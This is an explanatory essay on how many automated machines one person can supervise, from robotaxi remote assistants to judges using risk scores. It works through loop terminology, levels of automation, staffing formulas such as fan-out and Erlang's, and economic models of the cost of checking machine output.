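# How many machines one person can supervise, and the case for keeping final decisions human

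## What it means to supervise a machine or to take the final decision

Human supervision of a machine means that a person stays accountable for a system that can do some or all of its work unaided. The term applies to people with very different jobs, such as a remote assistant who responds to queries from dozens of driverless taxis and a judge who reads a risk score before ruling on bail.

The remote assistant sits at a desk, often far from the cars. According to *Advice, not control* (2026), a statement by the American robotaxi company Waymo, the company's assistants do not keep watch over any particular car. The car drives itself and sends an assistant a question when it meets an ambiguous situation. Its software then uses or rejects the answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, works similarly. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) gives an unusual road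 closure as an example of what prompts a question, and adds that a truck that gets no answer should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Remote assistants handle only exceptions, which are cases that the machine cannot settle and passes to a person.

The judge, by contrast, rules in every case, including the easy ones. A statistical tool uses facts about the defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, to estimate the chance that this person will miss a court date or offend again if released. The estimate has no effect by itself. The judge's ruling determines whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail. That ruling is the final decision, meaning the choice that takes legal or practical effect, whoever or whatever prepared it.

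One person can do the first job for more machines as each machine asks for help less often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each car asks one question every two hours and each answer takes a minute. Forty cars then send twenty questions an hour, which take the assistant twenty minutes to answer. If the cars ask half as often, eighty of them create the same amount of work, and if each asks once a month, about 14,400 do. Waymo claims to be moving in this direction. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, it attributes the drop in requests per mile to better software and forecasts further drops, but gives no figures.

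If the judge spends twenty minutes on each hearing, the judge can hold three an hour. A more accurate score doesn't raise that number, because the judge still hears each defendant, even when the tool's prediction is nearly certain. A good tool might shorten hearings somewhat, but each case still takes some of a person's time, so the number of judges needed grows with the number of defendants. Human time per case can approach zero only if the judge stops examining the cases. The review is then nominal, meaning that the person approving the decision lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

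Taking the final decision can turn into supervising a machine, though. A court could let software release everyone below a certain risk score and send only the rest to a judge. A hospital could let software clear the scans it classes as normal with high confidence and send the others to a doctor. The judge and the doctor would then handle only the exceptions, and they would see fewer cases as the software improved. Anyone who holds that final decisions must stay human opposes this change, and has to explain why the easy cases need a person too.

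### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe these arrangements by the person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a control system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

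The choice between approving and watching often depends on speed. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes human approval as suited to separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and watching as suited to work where a person may be too slow to approve each step. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, counts automated lending decisions as on the loop only if people can override them afterwards. Without that power, the same software is out of the loop, even if an employee sees every decision.

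The bail judge is in the loop. The taxi assistant fits none of the terms well, and "on call" would be closer. Waymo's assistants are not "on the loop", because they do not watch the cars, or "in the loop", because they do not approve ordinary driving. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator in its own letter that its staff are not "in the loop" until a car requests help, although it wrote in the same letter that they monitor the fleet. The distinction matters for safety because someone who watches may notice a mistake that the machine has missed, whereas someone on call hears only about difficulties the machine has flagged, and a car that misreads the road without detecting a problem will not request help.

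The loop terms also don't settle whose judgement prevails. Waymo's software may reject an assistant's advice, so formally the software makes the final decision about a manoeuvre even while a person is helping. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by federal accident investigators that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out because it relied on wrong information from an assistant, which the software was allowed to reject. Judges may likewise disregard a score, but a description of the arrangement doesn't show how often they do.

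*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the loop metaphor for most decision systems. A robot arm has a real loop, they argue, because information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to motors, whereas a system that sorts loan applicants has no such return path. They also point out that keeping someone "in the loop" in everyday speech means keeping them informed without expecting them to act, so the phrase can make a bystander sound like a controller. They call using the phrase as reassurance "humanwashing". This seems right as a complaint about marketing, but the loop terms still have some use if whoever uses them also says what happens when the person does nothing and what the person has the power to change.

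### Levels of automation

A finer scale comes from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully independent robots did not exist. The compromise was supervisory control, in which the machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. In one MIT system from about that time, the operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, saved the sequence, and could then run the whole task by pressing one button.

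Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels between full human control and full automation. The table paraphrases a revision from 2000, which Shneiderman reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The loop terms on the right match the levels only approximately.

| Level | Who does what | Loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | Full human control |
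| 2 | The computer lays out all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | The computer recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | The computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time | On the loop |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports | On the loop, if the person can still undo the act |
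| 8 | The computer acts and reports when the person asks | On the loop, under the same condition |
| 9 | The computer acts and itself determines whether to report | On call at most |
| 10 | The computer acts and disregards the person | Out of the loop |

The original bottom level was slightly different. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision.

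The step from level 5 to level 6 has the most effect on how many people are needed. At level 5 the machine does nothing until the person acts, so every case takes human time. At level 6 it proceeds unless the person intervenes, so a case need not take anyone's time. From there up, the better the machine, the less the supervisor has to do. *Supervisory Control Systems* (US National Research Council, 1983) already described operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

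Real systems move between levels. A robotaxi is near level 9 in ordinary driving, since it contacts a person only when its own software calls for it, but during that contact it may drop to something like level 5. Assistants at May Mobility, another company that answered the senator, can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the vehicle must validate any suggestion they make before acting on it. The scale has no level for that second check, in which the machine determines whether to act on a person's advice. The risk score is also hard to place on the scale, because it recommends nothing. The revision of 2000 helps by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A risk score automates the second stage and leaves the third to the judge.

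Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* reports Dekker and Woods's objection that such lists make design look like picking a number and assume that a machine can simply take a person's place. Shneiderman's more basic objection is that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. He thinks a good design can have plenty of both. His examples include surgical robots, which let a surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could.

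Shneiderman is right about the surgeon, but the example doesn't show how one person could supervise more machines. A surgical robot that takes a surgeon's full attention still needs one person per machine, however well it amplifies the surgeon's skill. Shneiderman also imagines regional centres, modelled on air-traffic control, that manage the flow of thousands of cars and change road speeds with the weather. Staff there would set rules for a whole fleet and hardly ever control the movement of a single car. Much of the hope that one person could supervise a very large number of machines seems to depend on replacing the surgeon's kind of control with this one.

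### Counting the ratio

The supervision ratio is the number of machines per supervisor on duty at one time, so 1:40 means one person supervising forty machines. People can easily mistake it for a measure of labour.

Machines that run day and night need three eight-hour shifts, so a ratio of 1:40 on duty requires at least three employees per forty machines. Covering weekends as well raises this to 4.2, because a week has 168 hours and each person works forty. Allowing six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training raises it to about 4.7. Actual rotas give similar figures. Interiano describes twelve-hour shifts at Aurora, four days one week and three the next, which average 42 hours a week and require four people per position before leave. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours and overlap by one, so 24 hours of cover take 27 rostered hours. A fleet at 1:40 on duty therefore employs roughly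 one assistant for every eight to ten machines.

The count of machines can also be misleading. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, a ratio of 1:43, but the 3,000 includes cars that were not on the road. If half were parked, the ratio for working cars would be about 1:21. Waymo treats its own operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. The 70 include the team that deals with collisions, police and towing, but not the mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, whom the fleet needs even when no car needs remote help. Where a company still keeps a backup driver in the car, at least one person supervises each car, however many people staff the remote desk.

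The ratio does not show how much help the machines need. Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. Even a raw count of requests could overstate the help needed, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Without figures on interventions, outsiders cannot tell whether 1:43 means that the cars rarely need help or that the assistants are constantly busy.

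Machines per person is not a useful measure for final decisions, because one scoring program can serve every court in a state. The equivalent measure is cases per reviewer per hour. A high figure may mean that the cases are easy to check or that nobody checks them. The way to tell is to compare it with the time a person needs to establish whether the machine's output is right. If that takes ten minutes and a reviewer signs off thirty cases an hour, each case gets an average of two minutes, and most of the reviews are nominal.

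### Reasons to keep a person

How far can the ratio of people to machines fall as machines improve, and what would justify keeping a person where a machine could work without one?

The arguments for keeping final decisions human are technical, legal and ethical. The technical argument is that a person catches the machine's errors, so the two together do better than the machine alone. The legal argument is that the law in some fields reserves a decision to a human, or gives the people affected by the decision a right to have a human involved. The ethical argument is that someone who stands to lose liberty, health or income is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it, since otherwise there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

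Greater machine reliability affects the technical, legal and ethical reasons for keeping final decisions human in different ways. The technical reason weakens as there are fewer errors left to catch, and it fails if reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones. A legal requirement stays in force regardless of the machine's accuracy, until a legislature changes it. The strongest version of the ethical reason would apply even to a machine that never erred, so its defenders have to say how much worse an outcome they would accept to have a human decide.

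## Formulas for how many machines one person can supervise

The simplest estimate of a supervision ratio divides the time a supervisor has by the time each machine takes up. Economists, roboticists and call-centre planners have each developed a version, differing mainly in its assumptions about when requests arrive and what a machine does while it waits.

### The span formula

The economists' version began as a theory of firms, which Luis Garicano introduced in 2000 to explain why organisations have layers. People with ordinary knowledge do the routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to experts, which leaves the experts free for hard cases. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Sloan and extends Garicano's model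 to firms whose workers are AI agents, mainly to study wages and output.

In their model each worker, human or software, spends one unit of time on one task. The task contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A worker with knowledge z solves the problem if its difficulty is below z, so z is also the share of problems the worker solves alone. The worker passes the remaining share, 1 − z, to a "solver". Each request uses up a fraction h of the solver's own unit of time, even if the solver turns out not to know the answer. With n workers, the solver receives n × (1 − z) requests. A firm that wants to use all of the solver's time therefore picks n so that

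h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

Suppose a task takes a machine an hour and a person takes six minutes to handle each request for help, so that h = 0.1. If the machine solves half its problems, one person can support 20 machines. At 90 per cent the number is 100, and at 99 per cent it is 1,000. As z, the share of problems the machine solves, approaches 1, the number of machines per person grows without limit, so under this formula the number of people per machine falls towards zero.

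The same arithmetic makes the ratio very sensitive to small errors in estimating how many problems a good machine solves. If the machine solves 98 per cent of its problems and the firm believes it solves 99, the firm will hire half as many people as it needs. When the machine solves only about half its problems, an error of one percentage point hardly matters, since the span is 20.4 at z = 0.51 and 20 at z = 0.5.

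The most consequential assumption is that a machine knows when it has failed. In the model a worker either produces a correct result or recognises that it needs help, and nobody spends time on the results that workers hand in as finished. That is the position of someone on call. If a person must also check the finished work, the checking takes time on every task the machine completes. Let v be this verification cost, again as a fraction of the supervisor's unit of time. The formula becomes

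n × [h × (1 − z) + v × z] = 1.

If checking an hour's work takes 72 seconds, v is 0.02. The ratio for the machine that solves half its problems then falls slightly, from 1:20 to about 1:17. It falls from 1:100 to 1:36 for the machine that solves 90 per cent, and from 1:1,000 to 1:48 for the machine that solves 99 per cent. Even a perfect machine would allow only 1:50, because someone would still spend 72 seconds checking each of its tasks. So once a person has to look at everything, a better machine soon stops improving the ratio, and only faster checking helps.

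Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add this kind of checking to Garicano's model. In their version, the AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and the rate of these errors need not fall as the AI becomes able to attempt more tasks. Only a person who knows the subject can tell these from correct answers. They compare four arrangements, in which the AI replaces junior workers, assists junior workers, replaces experts, or assists experts. In all four, as the AI improves, the number of junior workers per expert first falls and only later rises.

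For example, when AI takes over junior work, the firm at first needs fewer juniors, but about as many difficult cases still reach the experts, so each expert has fewer people below them. Later the firm hires juniors who know more. They check the AI's output and settle more cases themselves, which reduces the experts' load. Xu and colleagues conclude that a firm that cuts its senior staff too early will create a bottleneck. Their span counts people per expert, so it does not translate directly into machines per person, but their result undermines the assumption that every improvement in a machine lets one expert oversee more work.

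### Fan-out

Roboticists ask how many robots one operator can keep busy, and call the answer "fan-out". Suppose a robot runs for 30 minutes unaided and then needs two minutes of attention. While it runs, the operator has time to attend to fifteen others. One person can therefore keep sixteen going:

fan-out = time unaided ÷ time per interaction + 1.

The "plus one" counts the robot that the operator is attending to. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that Olsen and Wood proposed the ratio of the two times, without the extra robot, as an approximate optimum. This version of the fan-out formula matches the span formula, since both divide one person's time by the average demand of one machine.

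One operator can supervise sixteen robots without delays only if the robots stop one after another. If they stop at random moments, some have to wait while the operator helps another. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, with the same averages of 30 minutes and two minutes, between two and three of the sixteen robots are waiting at a typical moment. A robot waits more than five minutes on average for two minutes of help. The operator is still idle about a seventh of the time, because sometimes no robot has stopped. With eight robots, the average wait drops to a little over a minute.

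Olsen and Wood also tested people, who assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. Becker and colleagues report that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought that where it levelled off depended heavily on the task, so eight is not a general limit on human supervision. The result does show that a person may nominally be able to keep more machines running than they can use well.

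An operator who switches to a new machine has to work out where it is and what has gone wrong, and that time belongs in the denominator. If getting oriented adds one minute to each two-minute interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from sixteen to eleven. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of ways to control automated vehicles remotely at road works, lists switching costs among the open problems. It also repeats a question from Hashimoto and colleagues about how many more operators are needed when one person looking after N vehicles has to take over one of them. The answer could range from zero, if the other vehicles can run or stop safely alone, to N − 1, if each needs someone watching it.

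Machines can also ask for help less often. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, simulated a team of boats that monitor water under one operator. Without help, a boat would fail with a probability of 90 per cent if its battery was nearly empty, 40 per cent if it faced a dangerous stretch of water and 20 per cent if it was about to lose its connection. The boats learned by trial and error when to queue for the operator and when to carry on alone, given how many others were already waiting. This cut the team's idle time by up to 68 per cent compared with a rule under which every boat queued. The gain comes from accepting some failures, which take the operator extra time to repair. That may be acceptable for an empty boat, but a failure in a car could injure its passengers.

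A person can control far more machines if one command goes to all of them. Becker and colleagues put a game online in which players steered swarms of up to 500 simple simulated robots that all received the same signal. Players pushed an object through a maze fastest with about 130 robots. In another test, players who saw only the swarm's average position and a measure of its spread did better than players who saw every robot. This approach resembles Shneiderman's proposal for managing traffic as a whole. It avoids the fan-out limit because the operator never attends to an individual machine, but for the same reason it cannot help a robot that has a problem of its own.

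### The square-root rule

Fleets usually have a team of supervisors, and any free member can take the next request. Many call centres work the same way and plan their staffing with a formula that A. K. Erlang published in 1917. Its main input is the offered load, a, the hours of help that all the machines together request per hour. If 3,000 vehicles each need 42 seconds of help an hour, a is 35, so 35 people would be just enough if each request arrived exactly as a supervisor became free.

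They don't. If requests arrive independently and everyone gets an answer at once, the number of people busy at a given moment varies around an average of a, with a standard deviation of √a. A team of exactly 35 would therefore be short about half the time, and its queue would keep growing. The remedy is to add a margin of a few standard deviations:

staff ≈ a + β√a,

where β sets the quality of service. At β = 2 roughly 3 per cent of requests have to wait. Erlang's own formula gives this probability exactly for m people, where m is greater than a:

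P(wait) = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)! + W), with W = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a).

W covers all situations in which every team member is busy, and the other terms cover those in which someone is free. The square-root rule is an approximation of this formula that people can work out by hand.

The table applies the rule to three invented fleets in which each vehicle needs 42 seconds of help an hour and β = 2.

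| Vehicles | Offered load | People on duty | Supervision ratio | Share of time each person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 4 | 1:25 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 35 | 47 | 1:64 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 1,167 | 1,235 | 1:81 | 94% |

The ratio more than triples from the smallest fleet to the largest, although the vehicles are identical. A small team needs more spare capacity relative to its workload because a few simultaneous requests for help can occupy everyone, while in a large team these fluctuations average out. A company can therefore report a better ratio each year by adding cars, without improving its software.

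Adding machines and people cannot take the ratio past about 1:86, because each machine needs 42 seconds of help an hour and a person has only 3,600 seconds to give. At that ratio everyone would be busy all the time. Only fewer or shorter requests can raise the limit. If each machine needed 21 seconds of help an hour, the limit would double to about 1:171. The actual ratio would improve by less, from 1:64 to 1:115 for the fleet of 3,000 and from 1:25 to 1:33 for the fleet of 100, which would still need three people. A company that promises an answer around the clock needs at least one person awake however reliable its machines are, and for a small fleet this minimum may matter more than any engineering improvement.

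### Goodall's estimate for the United States

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used Erlang's formula to estimate that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if every vehicle drove itself.

Goodall used traffic surveys to estimate that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Each vehicle needs help once in 397 hours of driving, and each request takes five minutes. He based the limit on unanswered requests on how often airline pilots fall ill in flight, requiring that cars needing help find nobody free no more often than human drivers become incapacitated. This allows about one request in 11,000 to wait. He then added the day and night teams and doubled the total to cover days off.

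The figure of 19,072 therefore counts everyone on the payroll. Applying the square-root rule to the same inputs gives roughly 5,600 people on duty at the daytime peak, or about 1:4,500. The invented fleets in the table stay below 86 vehicles per person because each vehicle needs 42 seconds of help an hour, while Goodall's need about three-quarters of a second. The result depends mostly on this input. At the same five minutes per request, his estimate is about 7.2 million operators if each car needs help once an hour, 166,328 if it needs help once in 44 hours, and 878 if it needs help once in 10,000 hours. Keeping one request every 397 hours but changing its length to one minute or ten gives 4,074 or 37,538 operators.

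By contrast, a stricter standard of service requires few extra operators at this scale. Goodall found that tightening the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred per hour to one in a billion required only 6.3 per cent more operators. The increase is small because variations in demand average out over thousands of requests, as long as the requests are independent.

The 397-hour figure is a weak basis for the estimate. It comes from the reports that companies testing automated cars in California must file on "disengagements", when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. Waymo reported one per 17,847 kilometres for 2018, which Goodall converted to hours using the average American driving speed of 45 km/h. As he acknowledges, a disengagement is not the same as a request for help. A test driver may take over when the car has not requested help, and a driverless car may request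 help in situations where the test car missed the problem. Waymo's rate the year before was one per 44 hours, so one year's change in this figure cut the estimate by almost nine-tenths. The estimate is best read as showing that a very small workforce could be enough if requests were this rare.

Goodall also imagined a terrorist attack that put an extra million cars on the road during the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57 per cent of requests would have to wait, for an average of eight seconds, and on the day shift 16 per cent would wait for less than a second. These waits are short, but he assumed that each car would need help no more often than usual.

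### When many machines ask at once

Cars running the same software on the same streets tend to get into difficulty for the same reason at the same time. This happened to robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened the traffic lights. Such events break the assumption behind the margin β√a that each car's requests are independent of the other cars' requests.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) analyses what happens when requests arrive in batches, as they would under a scheme called look-ahead assistance. A car approaching an uncertain situation sends a description of it to a support centre, where software simulates several ways it could develop. Different people then advise on each version before the car gets there, so one car creates many jobs at once. The mathematics is the same if the batch comes from many cars that each create one job.

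For batches of a fixed size b, their approximation amounts to

staff ≈ a + β√(a × (b + 1)/2).

With b = 1, this is the ordinary square-root rule. Larger batches leave the average load unchanged but make it vary more. In the fleet of 3,000 vehicles, with an offered load of 35 and β = 2, the staff needed rises from 47 to 63 if requests come in batches of ten, and the ratio falls from 1:64 to 1:48. If requests in the 100,000-vehicle fleet come in batches of a hundred, it needs about 1,653 people instead of 1,235. Its ratio is then about 1:60, worse than the 1:64 of the 3,000-vehicle fleet with independent requests.

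Daw and colleagues show that planning from the total number of requests, as if batched requests arrived one at a time, always leads to too few staff. If driving doubles and the extra requests are independent, the staff needed grows, but by less than double. They project that Los Angeles, with about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis, would need about 1.8 times the staff. If the batches double in size instead, the staff must double too, and a large team loses its advantage.

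They nevertheless concluded in favour of remote support. Using General Motors' disengagement rate in San Francisco and New York taxi mileage, they found that a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more remote operators than cars, even with batches of around 500 jobs per request. Larger fleets did better still. But this is an easy standard to meet, because remote support is meant to need far fewer operators than cars. They also warned that the approximation becomes less reliable when requests are rare, and requests are becoming rarer as software improves.

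The extreme case is a batch that includes every car in a city. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) considers what would happen if a government ordered people off the roads. A similar case occurred in 2013, when the governor of Massachusetts asked Boston residents to stay indoors during the search for the marathon bomber. Authorities could stop automated cars by marking roads as closed on digital maps or placing traffic cones that the software will not pass. Passengers in a car with no steering wheel could only ask for a remote driver. Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If a request came from every vehicle at once, the requests would outnumber his 19,072 operators for the entire country by almost eight to one.

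The real shortage would be worse, because most of those 19,072 people would be off shift. The roughly 5,600 on duty at the daytime peak would face about 26 Boston cars each. At five minutes per car, they would need more than two hours, during which nobody would be available for the rest of the country. Five minutes may also be far too short, because if the software won't enter a closed road, the remote driver might have to drive the whole trip. An average American trip takes about 20 minutes, so the work would then take nine hours.

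No company would hire enough people to answer such a surge at once, or could reasonably be expected to. A high supervision ratio is therefore acceptable only if the machines can wait safely for an answer. A truck can wait in a long queue if it can pull off the freeway, as Aurora says its trucks should, but a car that stops in the path of an ambulance needs an answer immediately. The ratio a fleet can sustain depends as much on whether its machines can wait safely as on how often they request help.

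### Attention, rare events and wrong answers

All three formulas treat a supervisor's minutes as equally useful at any point in a shift. In the invented fleet of 100 vehicles, each of the four people is busy only 29 per cent of the time, and the rule counts them as ready the instant a request arrives. Experiments have repeatedly found that people's attention lapses when little happens. The fleet of 100,000 has the opposite problem, because each person is busy 94 per cent of the time, moving from one unfamiliar street to the next. An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Goodall that the twelve-hour shifts in his model might have to be shorter, with more breaks. If every operator rested for fifteen minutes in each hour, the payroll would rise by a third.

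Watching takes time as well, and none of the formulas includes it. If a supervisor has to glance at each vehicle for 36 seconds an hour, one person has time for at most 100 vehicles, even if they never ask for help. This limit doesn't apply to a supervisor who only responds to requests, but that supervisor won't see the mistakes that a machine fails to report. *What is worse than a back seat driver*, a paper on the remote operation of automated vehicles, notes that some proposed commercial models have more than 30 vehicles per operator. It argues that remote operation is fundamentally different from driving because operators have divided attention and a poorer sense of the vehicle's surroundings. If so, the reaction times of drivers in the car are a poor guide to how long a remote operator will need.

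Averages also hide rare, long events. A hundred requests of four minutes and one of 105 minutes have an average length of five minutes. The long request hardly matters to a team of a thousand, but it occupies a quarter of a team of four for most of two hours. The cause may be a collision that is also producing requests from the cars stuck behind it.

The formulas treat a request as settled once somebody has answered it, even if the answer is wrong. Answering faster raises the calculated number of machines per person, but Daw and colleagues cite an experiment with crowds of remote helpers in which the best decisions often came from those who took longest. Asking several people the same question tends to make the joint answer more accurate, but it multiplies the work. If three people answer each request in the fleet of 3,000, the batch formula gives a staff of 134 instead of 47, or about 22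 machines per person instead of 64.

The answers may also get worse as the machines get better. In the model of Ide and Talamàs, a machine passes the solver only the problems it can't solve itself. Suppose the solver can handle 99.5 per cent of all problems. When the machine solves half of them alone, the solver can answer 99 per cent of the rest. When the machine solves 99 per cent, the solver can answer only half of the rest, because only the hardest problems remain. The span formula still gives one person a thousand machines at that point, since an unanswered question takes as much of the solver's time as an answered one.

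## Economic models of whether supervision remains human work

The number of supervisors equals the number of machines divided by the number each supervisor can handle. If the number of machines grows 100-fold and the number each supervisor can handle grows 40-fold, the number of supervisors grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, Waymo's 3,000 cars and roughly 70 assistants on duty would become 300,000 cars and about 175 assistants. Waymo would need more assistants on duty, even though the number per car would have fallen by 97.5 per cent.

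Supervisors therefore keep their jobs if the fleet grows faster than the ratio, but better supervision does little to make the fleet grow. Suppose supervision accounts for a tenth of the price of a ride. Doubling the ratio then cuts the price by 5 per cent, and the company would need as many supervisors as before only if that made passengers take twice as many rides. Growth on that scale has to come from something else, such as cheaper vehicles or permission to drive in more cities. Eventually, once machines do all the driving, the fleet can grow only as fast as travel does, and any faster improvement in the ratio removes jobs. Goodall's figure of 19,072 operators for the whole United States is far more than Waymo employs at its remote desks, but very few compared with the number of people who now drive for a living.

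This arithmetic takes the ratio as given. Whether the ratio can rise forever depends on whether some part of supervision will always take human time. Economic models differ on this, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

### The cost of checking

As machine work becomes cheap, checking it becomes the scarce input, according to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Their model gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

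cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience.

Knowledge here includes public science and a firm's private data. The reviewer's experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict how a case will turn out instead of waiting to see. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a person's wage, and it checks the output if the cost of verification is within its budget for checking. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones.

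| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: machines do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: machines do the work and nobody checks it properly |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and nobody can cheaply establish whether it was good |

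The safe industrial zone is the "verifiable share" of the economy. If people can afford to check half of all tasks, and those tasks are no easier or harder to automate than the rest, then people can check half of the work machines do. When machines can cheaply do 40 per cent of tasks, 20 per cent of all tasks goes unchecked. When machines can do every task, 50 per cent goes unchecked, and more computing power cannot raise the verifiable share above 50 per cent.

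The ceiling that Catalini and colleagues derive follows almost directly from the two cost formulas, because computing power appears in only one of them. The role of waiting time is also debatable. If two results each take ten minutes to read, but one proves right or wrong after a day and the other after ten years, the formula makes the second about 3,650 times as expensive to check. They reason that a reviewer carries the risk of being wrong for the whole period. That makes sense for an investor, but a hospital that pays a radiologist by the hour would count only the ten minutes.

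More importantly for the case for supervision, the model also assumes that unverified machine work adds nothing to output and that some of it drains resources. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 would thus contribute nothing wherever checking it is too expensive. Because the model assumes that unchecked work is worthless, it can't show that checking is worth its cost.

The model's predictions are more optimistic for work that is much easier to check than to do. People can verify a mathematical proof, for example, without knowing how a machine found it. For other work, Catalini and colleagues expect reviewers to check samples. For the machine that solves 99 per cent of its problems, checking one finished task in twenty raises the span formula's ratio from 1:48 to about 1:500. Reviewers can estimate the machine's error rate from the sample, but they miss any errors in the other nineteen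 tasks.

### Why firms and workers skip the check

Suppose a check costs a firm $3 and prevents $10 of expected harm, $2 of which would fall on the firm. Society gains from the check, but the firm loses $1 by making it. Catalini and colleagues derive the general result that firms check too little whenever they bear only part of the harm. Their model also treats checking as partly a public good, because one firm's checks produce tools and precedents that its competitors can use. A liability rule that made the firm in this example bear more than $3 of the harm would lead it to make the check.

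An employee can have the same conflict with an employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task personally, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer loses more from each failure than the worker does. The worker normally does best by delegating every task or none, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. A tiny difference in checking skill can therefore move someone from doing every task to delegating every task.

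The paper uses illustrative values to show how this can hurt the employer. The worker succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks unaided and the AI at 65 per cent. A fast worker who is just good enough at checking to make delegation worthwhile gives the AI every task, corrects some of its errors and ends up at about 74 per cent. The saved effort compensates the worker for the lost percentage point, but not the employer. Workers who are poor at checking may delegate and not check at all, even if they are neither lazy nor biased, because correcting the errors they would catch is worth less to them than the effort of checking.

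Even willing reviewers run out of time as output grows. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates execution, which produces a first version, from evaluation, which judges whether it is right. Automated tests can check part of the output at any volume, and people check as much of the rest as they can. If tests cover 20 per cent of the output and people have time for half the remainder, 60 per cent gets checked. If output then doubles but people can check no more than before, the share drops to 40 per cent. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, assumes that review overload also slows engineers' other work. The curve he chose makes a software team's output peak and then fall. With his illustrative numbers, the peak comes at about 50 million tokens per engineer per month (tokens are the word fragments that language models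 process).

Some evidence that reviewers are stretched comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where Gan could observe both the papers and the reviewing. Reviews have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but they have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, but if reviewers were paying less attention, the number of reviews per paper wouldn't show it.

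### Work that stays human

Gan also offers the simplest model in which supervision never disappears. Human labour per unit of output is

e × s + (1 − e) × r,

where e is the share of a job that consists of execution, s is the human labour that each unit of execution still needs, and r is the share of evaluation that stays with people. In a job that is 60 per cent execution, with r at one half, a machine that takes over all the execution still leaves 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units of human labour per unit of output. The supervision ratio stops rising at that point, and from then on the number of supervisors grows in step with output.

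The floor exists only because Gan assumes that r is above zero, reasoning that nobody can fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgement. The model does derive that jobs with more execution lose proportionally more labour. When machines cut human execution work by 10 per cent, a job that is 60 per cent execution loses 7.5 per cent of its labour, and one that is 40 per cent execution loses 5.7 per cent. Gan also scored 19,265 descriptions of American work tasks and found that employment had grown more slowly in execution-heavy office occupations in every period since 2012. The pattern did not change after ChatGPT came out in 2022, so it looks like an older trend and is little evidence that AI is the cause. It also can't be used to estimate r.

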